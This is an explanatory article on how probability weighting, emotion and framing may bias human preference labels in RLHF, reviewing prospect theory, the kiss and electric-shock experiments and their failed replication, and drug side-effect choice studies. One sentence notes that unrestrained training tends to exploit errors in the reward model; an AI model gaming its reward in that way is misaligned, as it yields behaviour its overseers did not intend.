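# How emotion and wording affect human preference labels for risky outcomes, and what that does to reward models

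## How preference labels train a reward model, and how people weigh risks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, compares two outputs and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that labellers preferred. They then train the original system to produce outputs that score well. The method began with simulated robots and video games, and developers of language models now routinely use it or similar methods.

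Some of the outputs that labellers compare carry risk. For example, one answer to a medical question may recommend a drug that in rare cases causes a dangerous reaction, while the other recommends something safer that works less well. Psychologists and economists have reported for decades that people do not weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size. Some experiments suggest that the weighing changes further when the outcome stirs strong feeling or when the same risk is worded differently, though some of this evidence is disputed. If labellers treat risky outputs as experimental subjects treat gambles (options whose possible outcomes have stated or estimated probabilities), the distortion would pass into the reward model and then into the language model trained with it. This is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have given emotionally charged gambles to people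 doing real preference labelling for a language model.

### From a choice to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for later work. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they marked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a neural network to these answers so that it assigned a reward to whatever the agent did, and a standard learning algorithm trained the agent to collect as much of that predicted reward as it could. Contractors compared new clips as the agent improved, and the cycle continued. The steps are much the same for a language model, except that people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

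To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how choices come about. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β(V(A) − V(B))), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

V(A) is the value the labeller places on output A. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the labeller's choices follow the difference in value. With β = 1, the labeller picks the better output 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2. At β = 0, the labeller picks at random. In the limit of infinite β, the labeller always picks the better output, and each label becomes a hard constraint on the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this limiting case to treat several kinds of human feedback in the same way.

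People also make mistakes when the right answer is obvious, but the formula predicts an error rate that falls toward zero as the gap in value grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the contractor answered at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95 percent.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its scores r to make the observed labels as probable as possible. To do this, the developer minimises −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labelled pairs. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If 88 prefer A, it is ln(88/12), or about 2.0. The difference in score for this pair therefore depends on the share of labellers who chose A, whatever their reasons were.

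The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning in isolation. The labels also cannot determine β and the scale of V separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Developers usually set β to 1, so the scale of the learned scores includes its effect.

Economists call this formula the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many different people yields one score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure combines their comparisons, rather than a neutral "human preference". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a deliberately minimal approximation and does not claim that human values literally lie on one scale or follow a logistic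 curve. That is a fair defence of the model as a tool, but it also means that the model can represent whatever influences labellers' choices, sound or unsound, only through the score.

In the last step the system generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With language models, developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because unrestrained training tends to exploit errors in the reward model. Labellers never see most of the outputs from this stage. In the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. A skew in a modest number of labels can therefore affect behaviour that nobody labelled.

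### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Outsiders know little about how the large companies collect preference data. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the usual commercial arrangement. The developer hires a data vendor, agrees with it on long written instructions, and receives weekly batches of labels over perhaps six weeks, at around half a million dollars for a small contract. Developers want labels on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, because different models write differently. The labeller typically marks a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a choice between A and B before training, so a label given in alarm can look the same as one given with near indifference. Companies also collect labels from ordinary users, by showing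 them two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button.

Much of this labelling no longer involves people. In Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Training then proceeds as before. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a human label costs one to ten dollars or more and a model's label less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

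If most people overweight a small chance of a frightening outcome, human preference labels for such risks will be biased, and averaging over more people will not remove the error.

People still provide some preference labels. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to models. The exact mix of human and model labels behind the latest systems is unknown. According to Lambert, no open model has yet come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer gathered it. As a result, nobody outside the companies can say what share of comparisons involves a risky outcome.

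### Where risk enters a label

In the simplest case, an answer states the probability of a bad outcome. Suppose a user with a bad knee asks what to do. One answer recommends an operation and mentions a 1 percent chance of serious infection, and the other recommends exercises that help less often. The labeller has to decide how much the risk of infection should count against the operation.

More often, no probability is stated. Suppose somebody asks whether rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and one answer explains how to reheat it while the other advises throwing it away. The labeller must first estimate the chance of food poisoning, from knowledge or imagination, and then decide how much weight to give it. They might overestimate the chance tenfold, or know the chance but give it ten times the weight it should have. Both errors produce the same label, so telling them apart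 requires asking the labeller for an estimate as well as a choice.

Risk also matters when labellers judge an action rather than a piece of advice. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a robot that moves among pedestrians. It can slow down, stop, turn or carry on, and each move can have several outcomes depending on what the people around it do. They simulated each move 50 times and treated the spread of results as that move's outcomes. They also simulated the labellers. They point out that the standard comparison shows a person only one path for each option, which hides the spread.

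If a move leads to a collision 1 percent of the time, a labeller who watches one recording has a 99 percent chance of seeing no collision. A labeller who watches 50 recordings still has a 61 percent chance of seeing none. So labellers who judge from recordings may give a rare harm no weight, while those who read "1 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian" may give it a lot. The same problem arises when a software agent deletes files without a backup, because on most runs nobody needs the backup.

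### Expected utility and cumulative prospect theory

The traditional account of how a person should choose among gambles is expected utility. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the person. The value of a gamble is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising such a sum. The person must be able to compare any two options (completeness) and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a preference (continuity), and mixing the same third possibility into two options must not change which one the person prefers (independence). In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem when it reduces preferences to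 a single score, and argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for labelled preferences, which drift over time and depend on context and framing.

Independence is the condition that matters most for small risks. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. A person may prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for $300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for $100,000. Both choices seem sensible, but they conflict under expected utility, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning scaled down by the same factor, which cannot reverse the order of preference. The preference reverses because certainty and an even chance seem far apart, while one and two in a million seem alike.

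In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose. It differs from expected utility theory in three ways.

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the present state of affairs.
- Losses count for more than gains of the same size. In the usual form a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 · x^0.88.
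- People replace the probability p with a decision weight, which comes from a curve w(p).

Probability weighting is the name for the third departure. Prelec derived a convenient form of the curve from axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Lower values flatten the middle of the curve and steepen its ends. For every γ below 1 it crosses the line w(p) = p at the same point, 1/e or about 0.37; rarer events get too much weight and likelier ones too little. With γ = 0.61, the value that Tung and colleagues use for their standard simulated labeller, the formula gives these weights:

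| Probability p | Weight w(p) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.039 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.079 | 7.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the first row, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the probability by nine tenths but the weight only by half. The same insensitivity to changes in small probabilities explains people's choices between Allais's tickets. The weight falls by 55 percent when the chance drops from certainty to one half, but by only 14 percent when it drops from two in a million to one in a million.

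Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, but for their own formula, not Prelec's. Their formula with 0.61 gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 0.055. Prelec's formula gives it 0.057 with 0.69, and 0.067 with 0.65, the value Prelec uses to plot small probabilities. The eightfold overweighting in the table is therefore at the high end of a range that starts between five and six times.

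The general shape of the probability weighting curve has better support than any single value of its parameters. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* tested the curve without assumptions about how people value money, using series of questions that differed only by a common consequence. The results confirmed that the curve is concave up to a probability of about 0.40 and convex above it. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 versions of the theory to experimental choices, and the best one combined a power function for value, Prelec's weighting curve and a logit choice rule. That choice rule is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula, so it is natural to replace V with a prospect-theory value. However, Stott's result comes from experimental subjects, and people who label chatbot answers for a living may behave differently.

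With more than two outcomes, the theory weights cumulative probabilities, hence the "cumulative" in its name. Take an action with a 1 percent chance of losing 100, a 9 percent chance of losing 10, and otherwise no effect. The loss of 100 gets a weight of w(0.01) = 0.079. The loss of 10 gets the increase in weight when its probability is added, w(0.10) − w(0.01) = 0.111. The rare large loss thus counts almost eight times its probability and the more common small loss only about 1.2 times, so most of the excess weight falls on the worst outcome. Someone who follows the theory with the figures above would find the action as bad as a certain loss of about 6.8, more than three times the expected loss of 1.9.

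The same curve produces the opposite behaviour for rare gains. People overweight a small chance of a large prize, so they buy lottery tickets. Prelec sets out the full pattern that Tversky and Kahneman documented, in which people seek risk when gains are improbable or losses are probable, and avoid it when losses are improbable or gains are probable. A labeller could therefore be too harsh on an answer with a small chance of disaster and too kind to one with a small chance of great success.

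### Feeling, mood and wording

Standard prospect theory does not account for emotion. Its probability weighting curve, w(p), is the same whether someone risks losing ten dollars or a finger. The claim that emotion makes a difference is an addition to the theory, and discussions of it often conflate three things that a labelling study would have to separate.

The prospect of a stroke frightens people in a way that a large bill does not, even when they would rate the two as equally bad. Psychologists call outcomes like the stroke affect-rich. Because the feeling is a response to the outcome itself, it will affect the labels of many people on many days.

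A labeller who has slept badly or just read about a plane crash may be more cautious about everything for an afternoon, including comparisons that have nothing to do with planes. If such moods vary independently from one labeller to the next, they should mostly add noise, which lowers β in the Bradley-Terry fit. A mood that a whole team shares in the same week would tilt its labels in one direction.

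A framing effect is a change in choice caused by rewording alone. Suppose a backup tool rescues 50 files out of 100. One answer describes this as saving 50 files and another as losing 50. Under the value function above, a gain of 50 is worth about 31 and a loss of 50 about −70, though both answers describe the same outcome. Hiring more labellers does not reduce the effect, because the wording is part of the question and everyone who labels that item reads the same words.

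An experimenter can study the emotion an outcome evokes, the labeller's mood and the question's wording separately by changing one and holding the others fixed. This could mean replacing the outcome with a less emotional one of equal stated value, changing the labeller's mood before asking the same questions, or rewording a question without altering its facts. A result on one factor is weak evidence about the others. For example, a finding that sad people choose differently would not show that frightening outcomes distort how people weigh probabilities.

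A labeller can feel strongly about an outcome without making an error. Someone who would give up a great deal to avoid a stroke is reporting a preference, which expected utility theory represents by assigning a stroke very low utility. RLHF is meant to collect such preferences. If there is a problem, it is in how the labeller weighs the probability, and philosophers and economists can argue about whether even clearly overweighting a dreaded risk is a mistake.

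A single choice cannot show whether a labeller considers an outcome very bad or overweights its probability. One labeller might pay up to $79 to remove a 1 percent chance of a side effect because they consider it as bad as losing $7,900 and weigh the 1 percent correctly. Another might pay the same amount because they consider it only as bad as losing $1,000 but treat the 1 percent as 7.9 percent. (Both sums leave out the curvature of the value function, for simplicity.) If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the first labeller should offer $7.90 and the second about $39. A third kind of labeller would still offer $79, because they react to the thought of the side effect and hardly consider its probability. This is probability neglect, and an experimenter can detect it only by asking about the same outcome at more than one probability.

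## The kiss and electric shock experiments and their large replication

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) is the best-known evidence that strong feeling changes how people weigh probabilities. It reported that people preferred a dull prize to an exciting one when either prize was certain, but preferred the exciting one when the chance of winning was small. When a much larger project repeated one of the paper's experiments, the effect did not appear.

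### The original experiments

In Study 1, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. One group imagined they would certainly get whichever they picked, and 35 percent chose the kiss. The other group imagined having only a 1 percent chance of getting their choice, and 70 percent chose the kiss. These percentages and the reported test statistic fit two groups of 20, with 7 people choosing the kiss in the first group and 14 in the second.

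Expected utility theory does not allow this change because, as with Allais's tickets, cutting both chances by the same factor cannot reverse a preference. Prospect theory does not allow it either, because both prizes get the same decision weight:

w(0.01) · v(kiss) > w(0.01) · v($50) only if v(kiss) > v($50)

If people give a 1 percent chance the same weight whatever the outcome, that weight cancels when they choose between two outcomes that each have a 1 percent chance, however badly they misjudge it. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that the weight is the same for different sums of money but differs between outcomes that arouse different amounts of feeling.

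For example, suppose someone values the kiss at $40, and so prefers $50 in cash when both are certain. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for money gives a 1 percent chance a weight of 0.055, which makes a ticket with that chance of winning the $50 worth $2.75. A ticket with the same chance of winning the kiss is worth more than that if the chance has a weight above 0.069. At a weight of 0.10, the kiss ticket is worth $4, so the person picks it over the cash ticket.

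A second study compared two $500 coupons, one toward a summer trip to Europe and the other toward university tuition. People offered more for the trip coupon than for the tuition coupon when the chance of winning was 1 percent, and slightly less when it was 99 percent.

The shock study dealt with an unpleasant outcome and asked for prices instead of choices. Participants imagined that they faced some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or some chance of losing $20, and said what they would pay to avoid it. Later papers usually quote these median prices:

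| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Second price divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The expected loss in the money condition is 20 cents at 1 percent and $19.80 at 99 percent. People paid five times the expected loss to avoid the small risk and a little less than the expected loss to avoid the large one, much as ordinary probability weighting predicts. The price they paid to avoid the shock changed little, although the shock became 99 times as likely. At 1 percent they paid far more to avoid the shock than to avoid the loss, but at 99 percent they paid far less, so a general dislike of shocks cannot explain the result.

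### A curve that is steeper at the ends

Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the probability weighting curve is more S-shaped for affect-rich outcomes, meaning that it is steeper just above 0 and just below 1, and flatter in between. A person with such a curve reacts strongly when a dreaded outcome goes from impossible to barely possible, or from nearly certain to certain, but cares little whether its chance is 20 or 60 percent.

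*How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) illustrates the idea with a car crash. When people are told that the chance of a crash is zero, they picture a car in safe condition. When the chance is above zero, they picture the crash, and the picture is much the same at 1 percent as at 30 percent. If they respond to the picture, a 1 percent chance is enough to produce most of the response.

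This account belongs to a wider theory. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) observed that nearly all theories of risky choice assume people judge how good and how likely each outcome is and then combine the two by some kind of calculation. It proposed that feelings also influence the decision directly. Hsee co-authored that paper too, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

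The shock prices can be used to estimate roughly how extreme the probability weighting curve would have to be. If people pay the decision weight times what the outcome is worth to them, the ratio of their prices at 99 percent and 1 percent equals w(0.99)/w(0.01), regardless of the outcome's worth. In Prelec's formula, the money ratio of 18 corresponds to a γ of about 0.70, an ordinary value. The shock ratio of 1.4 requires a γ of about 0.06, which gives a 1 percent chance a weight of 0.33 and a 99 percent chance a weight of only 0.47. Someone with that curve who would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of the shock would pay about $21 to avoid a certain one.

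That last figure is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that many participants put a price on the thought of being shocked and barely adjusted it for the odds. That would be probability neglect, not an unusually curved weighting function. Two probabilities are too few to distinguish these explanations or to show the shape of the middle of the curve. The claim that the curve is flatter there comes from drawing a line between the ends. Later experiments on drug side effects, covered in the next section, used more probabilities and can distinguish the two explanations better.

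### The replication

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings in psychology. Before collecting data, they fixed their hypotheses and analyses and had other scientists review each protocol. They gave each experiment to about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They repeated only Study 1 of the 2001 paper, the choice between the kiss and the money.

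| | Original Study 1 | Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 7,218 |
| Chose the kiss, both options certain | 35% | 51% |
| Chose the kiss, both at a 1% chance | 70% | 47% |
| Effect size d (positive = as predicted) | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| 95% confidence interval for d | just above 0 to 1.74 | −0.13 to −0.03 |

The kiss was slightly less popular when it was unlikely, the opposite of the prediction. The odds of choosing it at 1 percent were 0.87 times the odds under certainty, compared with about 4.3 times in the original. With so many participants, even this difference of four percentage points is statistically significant (p = .002), but it is too small to support a new theory in which feeling has the reverse effect.

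The original result was fragile. If one of the 14 people who chose the kiss at 1 percent had taken the money instead, the same test would have given a p-value of about .06, above the usual threshold of .05. Samples of 40 fairly often produce large effects by chance, and journals have tended to publish the studies that found them.

The replication had room to detect an effect, because the shares choosing the kiss were close to half and could have moved in either direction. The project also detected other inconsistencies in choice. For example, it repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on whether shoppers would travel 20 minutes to save $5, and 49 percent said yes when the discount was on a cheap item, compared with 32 percent when it was on an expensive one. That effect was clear, though less than half its original size. Of the 28 findings the project tested, 15 replicated in the original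 direction by the conventional significance test, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

Klein and colleagues found that results across the project depended much more on which effect was tested than on who took part, and that it mattered little whether people answered in a laboratory or online. This makes differences between populations a less likely explanation for the failed replication. But the pattern is an overall one across 28 effects, so it doesn't prove that the kiss experiment would fail everywhere. Anyone who thinks it works in a particular group now needs to provide evidence.

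The difference between the original and replication results is large enough to matter for a reward model. Suppose developers treated the answers as preference labels and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each condition. With the original figures, the kiss's score relative to the money would go from −0.62 under certainty to +0.85 at a 1 percent chance, so the two models would rank the options in opposite orders. With the replication's figures, it would go from +0.04 to −0.12. The ranking would still flip, but only because people were almost evenly divided under certainty. A shift that small would rarely change the order of two outputs when labellers clearly prefer one.

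### What is left of the claim

The failed replication removes Study 1 as evidence for the theory and counts heavily against the theory's general form, which was meant to cover pleasant outcomes as well as painful ones. A labeller comparing two answers that each offer a small chance of something delightful is in roughly the same position as the participants in Study 1. Based on the best data, we have no reason to expect strong feeling to make the labeller overweight that chance.

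A defender of the theory could argue that a kiss from a film star is a poor test because it no longer excites people much. About half of the replication's participants preferred the kiss to money when both were certain, so it had some appeal, but people can want something without feeling strongly about it. This argument only helps the theory if researchers can measure in advance which outcomes are affect-rich. Otherwise, they could explain any failed test by saying that the outcome didn't evoke enough emotion.

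FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists no replication of the 2001 shock study. The only attempt it lists to repeat anything from the paper is Many Labs 2, which it records as failed. That large test used a pleasant, hypothetical prize, so it cannot show how people react to a painful outcome, and fear may well work differently from anticipation. The atlas can miss attempts, especially unpublished ones, but a prominent result that has gone so long without a recorded replication deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. The failure to replicate the kiss result from the same paper should lower that confidence further.

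Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants only imagined the pain, whereas *A shocking experiment* gave people choices between lotteries over electric shocks that they would actually receive. The paper argued that pain suits such work because almost everyone wants to avoid it, and a stronger or longer shock is reliably worse than a weaker or shorter one. Participants did misweigh the probabilities, but their estimated weighting curve was similar to those other researchers had found for losses of money.

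If emotion made the curve much more extreme, choices about real shocks should have shown it. However, this evidence is indirect, because it compares shock choices in one experiment with money choices in others that used different participants and methods. People who have just felt a few shocks may also come to treat them as levels on a scale, and so find them less frightening than someone who reads the word "shock" on a questionnaire. Labellers are usually more like the questionnaire reader, since they read about a dangerous reaction and do not experience it.

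In Study 1, people chose between two options, as they do when giving preference labels, but in the shock study they stated prices. The difference matters because the same person may choose one gamble yet put a higher price on the other, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. The result that survived replication therefore comes from the task that is less like labelling. Applying it to reward models requires assuming that people who barely adjust their prices for probability would also neglect probability when picking the better of two answers.

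### Money against things

Another objection is that something other than feeling produces the pattern in the shock prices. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, pointed out that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability because the sum is already a number. For example, 1 percent of $20 is 20 cents. Most other outcomes are not numbers, so there is no obvious way to take 1 percent of a shock or a kiss.

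People may therefore judge an item by how much they want it and allow only roughly for the odds. A $20 item can then be worth both more and less than $20, in the words of their paper's subtitle. A small chance of the item looks better than the same chance of the cash, because people multiply the cash by the odds and get only cents. A large chance of the item looks worse, because the same calculation leaves the cash near its full value. This explanation doesn't depend on emotion, so it should also apply to an ordinary item such as a stapler.

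The shock study cannot rule this out. It compared an outcome that was both frightening and non-numerical with one that was neither, so either difference could have made the prices less sensitive to probability. The choice between a kiss and $50 had the same flaw.

Rottenstreich and Hsee's second study partly addresses this objection. Both prizes were $500 coupons, one for a trip and one for tuition, so participants could do the same arithmetic for each. The trip coupon still became more attractive relative to the tuition coupon when the chance of winning was small. The emotional account predicts this shift, which a difference between money and things does not easily explain. But the study was part of the same small set as the failed one, and some participants may have thought of the trip coupon simply as a holiday and the tuition coupon as $500 off a bill.

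A later replication of related work does not help decide between the accounts. In 2004 Hsee and Rottenstreich argued that people are insensitive to the amount of an affect-rich good as well as to its probability. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* page, Feldman and Tam repeated that work in 2021 with mixed results. They confirmed one study, in which the stated value of a prize mattered less when the prize was music books than when it was cash. The effect explained about 1 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 percent in the original. That study tested amounts rather than probabilities, and it again compared goods with money, so McGraw and colleagues' explanation fits the result equally well.

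The two explanations predict different errors in preference labels. If emotion is responsible, labellers should neglect probability mainly when an outcome frightens or thrills them, and a small chance of a stroke should distort their labels more than a small chance of a lost afternoon. If the lack of numbers is responsible, they should be about equally insensitive to the probability of both outcomes. A lack of numbers would affect far more labels, because most of the harms an AI system's answers describe have no price. Researchers could also test it more easily, by stating a money equivalent for each harm and checking whether labellers then respond more to its probability.

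## Choices between drugs with side effects: are probabilities misweighed or ignored?

Testing whether people misweigh the probability of a dreaded outcome or barely use it requires many choices at many probabilities and a measure of how bad each person finds each outcome. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) used a procedure that provides both, and several later studies repeat it. Participants choose between two drugs, which is closer to preference labelling than naming a price is.

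### Pricing side effects, then choosing

In Study 1, 40 students at the University of Basel imagined having an illness that two drugs treated equally well. One drug always caused a side effect and the other never did. For each of 12 side effects, the students typed in how much extra they would pay for the drug that didn't cause it. The median was 10 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 50 to avoid memory loss.

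The students then made 13 choices between drugs, each with some chance of causing one side effect. They also made 13 matching choices between lotteries, which had the same probabilities but replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount that student had offered to pay to avoid it. Rottenstreich and Hsee had instead used the median price from a pilot group, so avoiding the shock might have been worth far more or less than $20 to any one participant.

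Finally, the students rated from 1 to 10 how much each outcome would upset them. On average, they rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the money they had offered to avoid it. Memory loss, for example, averaged 9.5, compared with 7.5 for losing the money. Pachur and colleagues therefore treated the side effects as relatively affect-rich and the sums of money as relatively affect-poor.

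The paper gives the example of a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A causes fever with a probability of 15 percent, and drug B causes insomnia with a probability of 10 percent. The expected losses are:

Drug A: 0.15 × 20 = 3.0 francs

Drug B: 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 francs

A student who goes by expected value picks drug B. A student who follows the minimax rule compares only the worst outcome of each drug and picks drug A, because fever is milder than insomnia. This student would still pick drug A if the chance of insomnia fell to 1 percent, which would cut drug B's expected loss to 0.25 francs. Minimax is an extreme form of probability neglect, as is the matching rule for prizes, maximax, which means taking the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely it is.

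Ordinary probability weighting can also lead the student to choose drug A. By the student's prices, insomnia is 1.25 times as bad as fever, so the student should pick drug A if w(0.15) is less than 1.25 times w(0.10). In Prelec's formula, the ratio of w(0.15) to w(0.10) is 1.26 when γ is 0.70, which just favours drug B, and 1.20 when γ is 0.61, which favours drug A. But standard prospect theory uses the same curve for every outcome, so this student should make the same choice in the money version. If the choice reverses, either the student treats drugs and money differently or at least one of the answers contains an error.

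### How often choices reversed

Study 2 replaced the side effects with 15 hotel amenities, such as a sea view or a massage, that participants could win in a raffle. Study 3 repeated Study 1 with more people and also recorded what participants looked at. Pachur and colleagues classified each participant by fitting expected value and minimax (or maximax) to that person's choices. They used the same logistic choice rule as the Bradley-Terry model, with a sensitivity parameter corresponding to β. If neither rule predicted the choices better than chance, they recorded the person as guessing or using some other strategy.

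| | Study 1: side effects | Study 2: hotel amenities | Study 3: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 80 | 96 |
| Pairs in which the choice reversed | 46.4% | 36.7% | 42.6% |
| Chose the higher expected value, money version | 61.0% | 83.9% | 71.7% |
| Chose the higher expected value, other version | 49.4% | 70.5% | 56.7% |
| Expected value fits best, money → other version | 60.0% → 30.0% | 94.4% → 58.8% | 72.9% → 19.8% |
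| Minimax or maximax fits best, money → other version | 5.0% → 45.0% | 4.4% → 38.8% | 20.8% → 76.0% |
| Neither fits, money → other version | 35.0% → 25.0% | 1.3% → 2.5% | 6.3% → 4.2% |

Pachur and colleagues call the difference between a person's choices in the two versions the affect gap. The reversal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who chose at random in either version would reverse half the time. The direction of the reversals is better evidence. In Studies 1 and 3, people followed expected value with money and minimax with drugs in 86 percent of the reversals where the two rules disagreed.

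If people had answered only the drug problems at random, that figure would roughly equal the rate at which they followed expected value with money. That rate was 61 percent in Study 1 and 72 percent in Study 3, so random answers do not seem to explain the whole gap for side effects. The margin is smaller for hotel amenities, at 90 percent against 84 percent.

The classification of individuals is less certain. In Studies 1 and 3, the two rules predicted opposite choices in about 39 percent of the problems, or roughly five out of 13, so a person's label as a minimax user depended largely on a handful of choices. The classification also allowed only two rules, so someone who weighted probabilities along a fairly flat curve had to be classed as an expected-value user, a minimax user or a guesser.

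### What people looked at

In Study 3, each problem appeared on a screen with eight closed boxes, four containing outcomes and four containing probabilities. Participants had to hold down the mouse button on a box to read it. In the money version, they opened outcome and probability boxes about equally often (5.6 and 5.5 times per problem), compared with 4.5 and 4.0 times in the drug version.

The drop is statistically clear but small. Probabilities still made up 47 percent of the boxes people opened in the drug choices, compared with 50 percent in the money choices. Participants whose choices best fitted minimax opened probability boxes 4.4 times per problem, although that rule doesn't use probabilities. So most people who appeared to neglect the probabilities had probably read them and then given them little weight. A labeller could likewise read a risk that an answer states plainly and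 give it little weight.

The order of the clicks also changed slightly. Someone multiplying an outcome by its probability would normally look at both for one drug before turning to the other. Participants did this less in the drug version and more often compared one outcome with another, as minimax requires. This difference only just reached statistical significance.

### A flatter curve or no curve at all

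Pachur and colleagues point out that if people overweight small probabilities of dreaded outcomes, as Rottenstreich and Hsee propose, it might help to draw less attention to those probabilities. If people instead neglect probabilities, it should help to draw more attention to them.

To compare the explanations, they pooled everyone's choices and fitted prospect theory with a two-parameter curve:

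w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

As in Prelec's formula, a lower γ means less sensitivity to changes in probability. The second parameter, δ, raises or lowers the whole curve. The estimated γ for money was 0.34 in Study 1 and 0.60 in Study 3, while for side effects it was 0.001 in both studies.

At 0.001 the curve is nearly flat. A side effect gets about the same weight whether its chance is 1 percent or 90 percent, which is about 0.84 with the δ from Study 3 and about 0.09 with the δ from Study 1. When both drugs' side effects get the same weight, it cancels, as it did in the choice between the kiss and $50, and only the outcomes matter. Prospect theory with this curve therefore makes the same predictions as minimax, except when an outcome is certain.

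This is why prospect theory and minimax practically tied on the side-effect choices. Pachur and colleagues scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower scores are better. In Study 1, prospect theory scored 713.4 and minimax 714.4. In Study 3, they scored 1,411.3 and 1,410.0. Differences this small amount to odds of less than two to one in favor of the better-scoring model. Coin tossing would have scored 720.9 in Study 1, so neither model described those drug choices well.

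Pachur and colleagues found no clearly best model for affect-rich problems in general, but their figures for hotel amenities strongly favour prospect theory (1,247 against 1,310). γ was also about the same for amenities as for money (0.62 against 0.60). The pooled data therefore give no evidence that people are less sensitive to the probability of pleasant outcomes, which is consistent with the failure to replicate the kiss experiment.

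Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, collected enough choices to compare the explanations person by person. They gave 82 students 44 drug problems and 44 matching money problems. The probabilities included very small and very large ones, such as 0.3 and 98 percent, because a curved weighting function is steepest near the ends, while minimax predicts no response to probability anywhere. Half the students saw their own price beside each side effect. Converted from percentages to people, the results were:

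| Best description of the person's choices | Money (82 people) | Side effects alone (42) | Side effects with prices (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| Minimax | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Neither better than coin tossing | 4 | 17 | 18 |

Prospect theory described almost everyone's choices about money. For side effects, it described the choices of 25 of the 82 participants, minimax described those of 22, and neither described those of the other 35. In the earlier Study 3, which compared minimax only with expected value, minimax fitted 76 percent of participants. The fall to 27 percent may be partly due to different problems, but many of the people classified as minimax users in Study 3 probably gave probabilities some weight.

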